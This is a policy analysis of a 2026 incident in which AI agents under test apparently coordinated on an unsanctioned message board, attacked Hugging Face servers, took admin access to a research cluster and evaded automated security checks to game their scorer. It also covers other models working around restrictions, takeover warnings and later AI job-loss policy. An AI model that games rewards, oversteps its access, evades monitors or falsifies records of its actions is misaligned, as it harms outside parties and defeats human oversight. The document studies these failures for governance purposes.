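METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would help the others. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to get around.

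The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company began to shut the tests down on 19 July. Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI says its own security alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In either case, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

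METR's evidence is strongest on what the agents did and why. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards worked. The main evidence on training is OpenAI's own finding that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is believable because it reflects badly on the company.

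### Other incidents of 2026

In several other cases, the models had no barrier to break. An outside contractor's setup error gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's systems. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports this case and 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given those models internet access on purpose. Its tests show that an expert public body can also misjudge what a model will do.

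Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

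In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that two months passed before anyone detected and reported this. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, well behind the frontier, and rules that apply only to the most capable models could fail to cover cases like this one.

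### What each measure would have required

Only California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were in force in July, and the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The table includes the other measures as if they had been in operation too.

| Measure | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow the company's own safety framework | No specific duty | No incident report |
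| EU AI Act | Little for a model that is not on the market | No clear duty | Perhaps a report, if a released model was involved |
| FRONTIER Act | Open records on internal models to a licensed verifier | Obey any emergency suspension | Report within about 72 hours |
| White House accord | Monitor models and keep them out of other systems | Have an internal team check that staff fix problems | Report to a board committee |
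| Pacing | Move resources out of risky research, if past a threshold | No specific duty | Perhaps slow down until safeguards improve |

SB 53 did not require a report because the attack injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. The law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, as KQED explains. The state agreed that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI could still have broken SB 53 by violating its own published framework. The state's complaint accuses the company of ignoring internal policies but bases its claims on other laws.

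Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release, which may well cover the research model because OpenAI never put it on the market. The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part in the attack, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the main intrusion. But the Act defines a serious incident fairly narrowly, as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental-rights law (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A theft of data and code from an AI company might qualify as serious harm to property, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

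OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about a separate incident, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the agents after OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed them. A duty to report only helps once someone has noticed the incident.

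Of these measures, the FRONTIER Act would have required the most. A verifier with access to OpenAI's internal records could have asked in June why agents were on the internet. But the bill requires findings only every six months, and 46 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the main intrusion on 11 July. A verifier who visited once in each six-month period, at a random time, would have had about a one in four chance of arriving during those 46 days.

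The bill's reporting rule might have helped more. If the agents' internet access in May counted as a loss of control, the government should have heard about it by the end of the month, six weeks before the attack. That assumes the team that saw the agents would have told whoever files the company's reports. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the service failure in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the information might have stayed within the team.

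The White House accord covers almost exactly this kind of failure, since the companies promise to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Its second layer, an internal team that checks whether staff fix problems, also addresses the missed warnings, but the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores them. The government's separate voluntary testing framework would probably have missed the research model. Nolan reports that officials want companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and OpenAI had no plans to launch this one.

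Pacing would not have forbidden a hacking test, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had crossed any threshold for automated AI research. Pacing might have mattered most afterwards, when OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs while its competitors were free to continue. An agreement on pacing could have applied the same delay to all of them, so OpenAI would have lost less ground by waiting.

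A much narrower rule would require a developer to stop an evaluation whenever a model gets outside its test environment, and to restart only after somebody independent of the project agrees. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Under this rule, the signs in May, the alert in June and the service failure in July could each have led OpenAI to stop the tests and prevent the attack. Each stop would delay testing by a few days, and frequent false alarms could make staff reluctant to raise the alarm.

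None of these measures guarantees an independent investigation after an incident. METR wants investigators to establish which training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigation could not cover these questions, so other developers still have to rely on OpenAI for the most useful lesson, how to avoid training a model that behaves this way.

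### Suing the developer

Courts can punish a developer even where no AI law applies. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test of carelessness. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs B when

B < P × L

where P is the chance of harm without the precaution and L is the size of the harm. If stopping a test would cost $1 million, and continuing carries a 10% chance of $50 million in damage, the expected harm is $5 million and the developer should stop. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a financial reason to make the same calculation.

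In its complaint, California treats the break-in as this ordinary kind of carelessness, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it also supports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

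A public-nuisance claim can prevent harm as well as punish it, because the court may order a company to remove a danger. It can also force the company to disclose information, though slowly. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages.

On 12 November, a coalition of consumer and online-safety groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If the coalition won, a judge would in effect impose a pause that no legislature had designed.

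Liability is least effective at preventing the worst outcomes. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay more than $1 trillion, so it has no more financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. If the disaster is bad enough, there may be nobody left to sue. Lawsuits over smaller incidents can still help, because the carelessness that lets AI agents into one company's servers might also contribute to something much worse.

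### When is a measure worth its cost?

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and a measure would cause a loss of 10 units but remove 5% of the risk. The measure's expected benefit is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 5% and by 10,000.

| Chance of catastrophe without the measure | Expected loss | Expected benefit of the measure | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | −5 |
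| 2% | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | +40 |

People can therefore agree completely about what a measure does and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Someone who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely should use the average, 5.5%. The expected benefit is then 27.5 and the net gain is 17.5, so the measure is worth adopting.

This calculation leaves out developers who are not subject to the measure. Suppose these developers are less careful, so the same work is three times as dangerous when they do it, and the measure drives 2% of all frontier work to them. The risk from that work rises from 2% of the original total to 6%. This adds four percentage points, so the measure removes only 1% of the risk instead of 5%. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the benefit falls to 10 and only just covers the cost. If 3% of the work moved, the measure would increase the total risk.

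How much work moves depends on what the measure requires. A company is unlikely to relocate its research to avoid filing an incident report, but a ban in one country could send a lot of research abroad. This is a good reason to doubt the 5% figure whenever a proposal covers only some of the leading developers.

The same numbers apply to the evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe. If a government could find out whether the risk was 1% or 10% before deciding, it would adopt the measure only in the second case. Its expected gain would be half of 40, or 20, compared with 17.5 for acting immediately, so the information is worth up to 2.5. But if the delay weakened the measure so that it removed 4% of the risk instead of 5%, the expected gain from waiting would fall to 15, and the government would do better to act at once.

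Expected-value arguments become unreliable when the possible loss is very large. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10 million instead of 10,000, the measure would be worth adopting at a risk of 0.002%. Nobody can distinguish a risk that small from zero, so the argument could justify almost any restriction. Critics of regulation are right to object to this. The best response is to look for measures that are useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

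### IFP's five criteria

IFP takes this approach to the risks of automated AI research. Under its criteria, a near-term policy should:

- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
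- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

The third criterion deals with uncertainty about the size of the risk, and the fourth with the danger of moving work to less careful developers. A duty to report escapes from test environments does well on all five criteria. Better computer security for hospitals and power companies does too, since criminals will attack them whether or not an AI system gets out of control. A ban in a single country does badly on the fourth, because foreign rivals could continue the banned work.

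Secret government reviews may fail the fifth, because officials who decide in private which models may proceed can favour companies they like, and outsiders will struggle to prove it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whom Nolan quotes, called the White House's testing framework a "de facto licensing regime".

The criteria are themselves biased towards preparations that impose little burden and against strong restrictions. That is sensible if governments will have time to do more later. But if AI research is fully automated soon, preparations that seemed prudent could be far too little.

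### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP. In METR's simple forecasting model, AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. Both estimates extend current trends, which may not last.

The most direct evidence on research skill comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tested how well AI models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

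Making one part of research 2.3 times as fast speeds up the whole process by less than that. If running experiments takes half of a project's time and better choices cut that time by a factor of 2.3, the project finishes about 1.4 times as fast. The other half, which might include preparing data or waiting for a large training run, soon becomes the main limit on speed.

This may help explain why rapid gains in research skill have been hard to see in overall progress. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Epoch AI had dated an earlier acceleration to April 2024, so progress was already fast but not visibly getting faster. METR's inquiry in the autumn did find that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks.

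IFP also describes ways that full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress. Developers could run short of data, or models that excel at mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might improve much less at work that is hard to grade. The evidence is therefore strong that AI can do more and more of the research, but much weaker that progress is about to accelerate sharply.

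Even a moderate acceleration in AI development would raise the risk of losing control if safeguards did not keep up. Suppose a company needs six months to develop and test a monitor for each new generation of models. If generations arrive every eight months, the monitor is ready before the next one arrives, but if they arrive every four months, it is always out of date. Better automated safety research could shorten the six months, which is why IFP would move resources to that research after a company crosses a threshold.

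### Two warnings and a sceptical reply

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the speech in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to manipulate the scoring. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

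The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the mechanism Christiano describes. The agents pursued high scores so hard that they attacked another company to learn how the scoring worked, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The incident is much weaker evidence for the three-year forecast, which also depends on how fast abilities grow and how well developers respond. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

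Sceptics can reply that the incident had ordinary causes and remedies. OpenAI told its models to hack, removed safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and carried on after several warnings. The agents were trying to pass a test. In the cases METR saw where they reasoned about falsifying records of their own actions, the aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. The Next Web reports that they did evade automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but put less effort into avoiding humans. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. The company's automatic review system would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

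This result is the best argument against concluding that a takeover is near, and it supports monitoring and isolation over a general halt. But a 100-fold reduction may not be enough at scale. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, reducing that to one in 100,000 still leaves 100 cases in 10 million runs. The result also applies to public use of ChatGPT, whereas the incident began inside the company with a model the public never saw. Developers remove safeguards in such tests because they need to know what a model can do, so the risk will not disappear when they improve their products.

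Incidents over the next year should help settle the disagreement, provided companies report them. If OpenAI and Anthropic repair the faults they have found and escapes per million test runs become rarer, even as models improve, the sceptics' explanation will look right. Requiring every developer to make the same repairs would then remove much of the risk. If escapes continue at the same rate despite the repairs, or if models begin to get around monitoring that used to work, better monitoring and isolation will not be enough, and the argument for pacing will be much stronger.

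## What can governance do about lost jobs?

Better monitoring and isolation would not help a call-centre worker whose employer buys a chatbot that works as advertised. Labour disruption also depends on the separate decisions of thousands of employers. An auditor can establish that a model can handle customer complaints, but not how many firms will buy it or whether they will dismiss staff, hire fewer people or take on more customers.

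Governments can learn from experience with lost jobs in a way they can't with catastrophes. People lose and find jobs every month, and officials can see the changes in payroll records and correct a policy that fails.

AI could raise or lower total employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive and so raise demand for them. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the net effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

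### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks, and divides them into five groups.

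Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

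The difference arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not because they laid more off. Young workers in these occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, as did other young workers. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common. Where people mostly worked with the model, there was no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

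### Why a 19% gap is not a 19% loss

The gap is a difference between two groups, so it can grow without any job disappearing. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in unexposed ones. If ten would-be programmers become nurses instead, the groups change to 90 and 110. The exposed group is now 18% smaller than the other, but 200 people still have jobs.

Something like this happened in the ADP records. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers at the start, so the decline in those occupations took about six percentage points off the age group's employment. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that, and the group's total employment fell by 1.9%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The programmers who became nurses may still have lost something that employment figures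 do not measure, such as higher pay later or the use of a degree.

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adjusting for each one and then comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Remaining gap for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
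| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjustment for education makes most of the difference, and there are two possible interpretations. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case AI explains at most about half of the gap. Or AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

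The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. Young people's employment in those occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain and returned relative employment to normal in late 2022. The end of the boom cannot explain the 17-point fall that followed.

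The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a national census survey, and the survey gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and disagree most about education, health and public administration. There is therefore good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed office jobs, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

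### France, Canada and the call centres

French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Gizmodo quotes an Irish government report that also found change was coming "mainly through changes in hiring and entry".

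Statistics Canada was more sceptical in a November study. MoneySense reported the study's main conclusion under the title *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to Head Topics, the study found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young people generally. An earlier study by the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, though more slowly for younger and less educated workers.

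The Bank of Canada finds a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations since 2019, because unemployed people now take longer to find such jobs. Workers lose or leave these jobs about as often as less exposed ones. This result does not contradict Statistics Canada's, because a comparison that begins in 2019 includes the pandemic. In both the Canadian and the American findings, the problem lies in hiring.

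Call centres are a harder test, since answering customers is among the tasks that chatbots do best. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

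Revelio Labs also followed the people who left. Among those in middle-income countries who changed occupation, 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These workers are harmed more by lower pay, which wage insurance covers, than by permanent unemployment.

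The Philippines seems to contradict this account. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. But that industry includes much more than call centres, so both figures can be right. AI may also help companies move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. An American call centre could then close because AI made it easier to move the work to people in Manila.

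### Reporting AI layoffs

Governments could start by asking employers how much AI contributed to layoffs. American law already requires most employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act by Obernolte and Trahan would add a statement to that notice whenever AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff. The employer would have to describe the AI and how the company used it, estimate the percentage of the job losses that AI caused, and list any retraining it had offered. An honest estimate would be enough to comply. The requirement would begin a year after enactment.

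Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a broader reporting requirement in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor, including on positions they left unfilled because of AI. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

The wider scope matters because layoff notices do not measure hiring. If a bank cuts its graduate recruitment from 200 a year to 50 without dismissing anyone, it files no notice. Gizmodo reports that the accounting firm PwC abandoned a plan to hire 100,000 people and that its chairman gave AI as a reason. No notice under the Obernolte–Trahan draft would record those jobs.

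Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Critics accuse some companies of blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because investors would rather hear about automation than falling sales. Other companies have reason not to mention AI. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and almost no employers answered yes in the first year. Officials would learn more by comparing a firm's payroll with its spending on AI than by asking why it cut jobs.

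### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in wages. If a worker who earned $60,000 loses her job and finds another that pays $45,000, insurance that covers half the difference for two years would pay her $7,500 a year. Because the payments start when she takes the new job, which is when unemployment benefit stops, they give her a reason to accept lower-paid work sooner.

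For 100,000 such workers the programme would cost

½ × $15,000 × 2 × 100,000 = $1.5 billion

This is about $9 for each of the roughly 160 million Americans in work.

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. From 2002, its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, offered it to those aged 50 and over. It usually paid half of the lost earnings for two years, up to a total of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra taxes they paid and the benefits they did not claim covered the programme's cost.

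An older Canadian trial, the Earnings Supplement Project, was less encouraging. In the 1990s it offered a random group of displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who found such work in time by only about four percentage points and had little effect on unemployment benefits. A government should therefore not count on the programme to pay for itself, though it would still protect workers' incomes.

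No American programme now offers this to workers replaced by AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only losses from trade, and its authority to accept new groups of workers expired in July 2022. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* listed similar help for AI displacement among its ideas. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would spend $1 million on a study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" and require a separate report on policy options, which may include wage insurance.

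The study would have to work out who qualifies. Trade officials could check for rising imports to judge whether trade had caused a job loss, but there is no comparable record for AI. A simpler rule would cover anyone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, whatever the cause. That would help more people and cost more, but it would avoid years of argument about whether AI or a recession caused the job loss.

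The calculation changes greatly if losses are broad.

| Workers who each lose $15,000 a year | Cost over two years | Cost per American in work |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.5 billion | $9 |
| 1 million | $15 billion | $94 |
| 10 million | $150 billion | $938 |

Even the estimate in the last row may be too low. If ten million people look for work at once, they will compete for the same jobs and accept lower pay. A loss of $25,000 each would raise the cost to $250 billion.

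Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who cannot find a job, graduates who never had a salary to insure, or people who keep their jobs on lower pay. If AI reduced the pay of 40 million workers who kept their jobs from $60,000 to $57,000, they would lose $120 billion a year and none of them would qualify. Wage insurance is better suited to a limited number of experienced workers who have to change occupation, as in the call centres, than to the young Americans in the ADP data.

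### Retraining

Retraining has the widest political support. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked the Department of Labor to use existing money to rapidly retrain workers displaced by AI. This is executive policy, so it doesn't entitle any worker to retraining. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would ask states to consider new forecasts when they list in-demand occupations. Those lists influence which training receives public money.

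The results of past programmes vary widely. A large federal experiment, reported in 2017, randomly assigned job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. Over 30 months, individual advice from staff raised earnings, but access to training money added little. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is more positive about Trade Adjustment Assistance. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, which created a rough natural experiment. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had largely disappeared by the end.

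The training programmes that have done best prepare people for a particular industry and involve employers. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training. But these programmes chose applicants carefully, and most participants were low-paid workers seeking better jobs rather than displaced professionals trying to avoid a pay cut.

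AI makes it harder to choose what to retrain for than it was during the trials, because someone who starts a two-year course today has to guess what models will be able to do in 2028. A laid-off machinist who trained as a bookkeeper in 2005 could expect the occupation to last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, which is some evidence for favoring apprenticeships over classroom courses. Subsidies for hiring beginners would also address the shortage of first jobs more directly than wage insurance.

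### Taxes on AI and capital

In October 2025 Senator Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Anthropic's list of ideas includes taxes on computing power or on the tokens that models generate. None of these is law in the United States.

A tax on automation might slow it or raise money for the people it harms. The argument for slowing automation is that the tax system already favours machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate of more than 25%, compared with about 5% for equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. The lower rate may lead a firm to replace a worker with software that is no better and, before tax, no cheaper.

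*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis et al., 2021) found that the American manufacturers that gained most from a tax break on equipment bought more equipment and employed more people. A tax on all capital could therefore reduce employment. A tax only on replacing workers would avoid this in theory, but tax officials would have to decide whether software had replaced a worker or helped one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only estimate this from samples of conversations.

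Taxing AI sales to raise money is easier. If American AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough to pay 800,000 people $7,500 each in wage insurance. Customers, including hospitals and schools, would probably bear much of the tax through higher prices, and some would buy from foreign developers or run free models on their own computers.

### Shared ownership and cash payments

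If AI moved a large share of national income from wages to profits, helping people into new jobs would not be enough. For the most disruptive scenarios, Anthropic's paper suggests national investment funds that own part of the AI industry. Sanders would instead require large companies to give shares to their workers. This would help people who keep their jobs at successful companies but not people who lose their jobs.

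The usual model for a public fund is Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. In a study first published in 2018, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment in Alaska, though more people worked part-time. An AI fund would have to be very large to pay more than Alaska's does. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of about 265 million American adults $151 a year.

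Cash payments can be larger if taxes finance them. In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. According to the first results, in Eva Vivalt and colleagues' *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), the larger payments led people to work a little over an hour less per week and did not lead to better jobs. For workers displaced by AI, cash therefore looks more useful as income than as a way back to work.

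Giving $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than 2,000 times as much as the $1.5 billion wage insurance programme. Present evidence of job losses comes nowhere near justifying this spending. If AI did most of the work people now do, the economy might produce enough to pay for it, provided governments could tax the profits.

### Would slower AI protect jobs?

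Some politicians would rather prevent job losses. In December 2025, Sanders called for a halt to new data centres, partly so that the public could decide who benefits from AI. Unions have negotiated narrower limits. The contract that dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated port equipment for six years. This binding limit works because ships cannot easily avoid those ports. A company that agreed not to use chatbots, however, could lose customers to a competitor that used them. French research found that firms adopting industrial robots added workers while their competitors shed them.

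A limit on frontier development, such as pacing, would leave employers free to use the models they already have, and many are only beginning to do so. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April for the Banque de France. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, but only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

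In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) described in May, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because successful firms may both buy more AI and hire more people. But the French forecasts suggest that existing AI models could still change employment a good deal.

How much a slowdown would help depends on whether the remaining job losses would come from today's models or future ones. Suppose today's models would eventually remove 4% of current jobs, including 1% already lost, and future models would remove another 2%. Stopping frontier development now would prevent the 2% loss, but not the 3% still to come from today's models. If future models would instead remove 20%, stopping would prevent most of the remaining losses. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.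 If organisations take as long to adapt to AI as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have more time to help workers, even without a slowdown.

Slowing AI development to protect some workers also delays AI's benefits for everyone, which wage insurance does not. That delay may be justified to avoid a catastrophe, but governments can compensate people for lost wages afterwards. Job losses are therefore a weaker reason to limit frontier development than loss of control is, unless jobs disappear too fast for any programme to keep up.

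### The data that would show which response fits

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally have data on every job in the economy, with each worker's age and occupation recorded at frequent intervals. Adding each employer's use of AI would show whether hiring falls after a firm adopts it or fell beforehand for some other reason, and these patterns would favour different policies. The ADP records cannot be used to distinguish them because the firms are anonymous.

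| What the records show | Response that fits best |
|---|---|
| Experienced workers lose jobs and move to worse-paid ones | Wage insurance |
| Beginners cannot get hired, but other occupations are growing | Apprenticeships, hiring subsidies and training for those occupations |
| Pay or employment falls in most occupations while profits rise | Taxes on profits or capital, shared ownership and cash |
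| Hiring falls just as much at firms that do not use AI | Ordinary measures against unemployment |

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would fill some of the gaps. It would require national surveys to include questions about AI within a year. Within 18 months, it would require published figures on how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 that AI affects. AI developers and employers could volunteer anonymous data on how people use AI at work. The Department of Labor would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead, and publish a score for each forecast once the results were known. The draft allots $18 million to these forecasts. It would also create a workforce research centre, which would get no new money and would close after four years.

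To tell whether slowing frontier models would protect jobs, researchers would also need to know which model each firm uses. If firms that keep an old model for two years continue to cut hiring as they learn to use it, much of the drop in hiring comes from adoption. If hiring falls mainly when firms switch to a better model, further progress at the frontier matters more.

Records alone cannot show which programme helps most. Under the draft, the study would consider pilots with random assignment, which could start before the losses are large. A government could divide 8,000 workers who had recently lost jobs in exposed occupations into four equal groups at random. One group would get wage insurance, one industry training and one cash, each with a budget of $15,000 per person, while the fourth would get only the usual services. If the standard deviation of workers' yearly earnings were about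 $30,000, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about $2,700 a year between any two groups. It would cost up to $90 million, or 6% of the $1.5 billion programme. Young people who have never had a steady job would need a separate trial, with hiring subsidies or apprenticeships instead of wage insurance.
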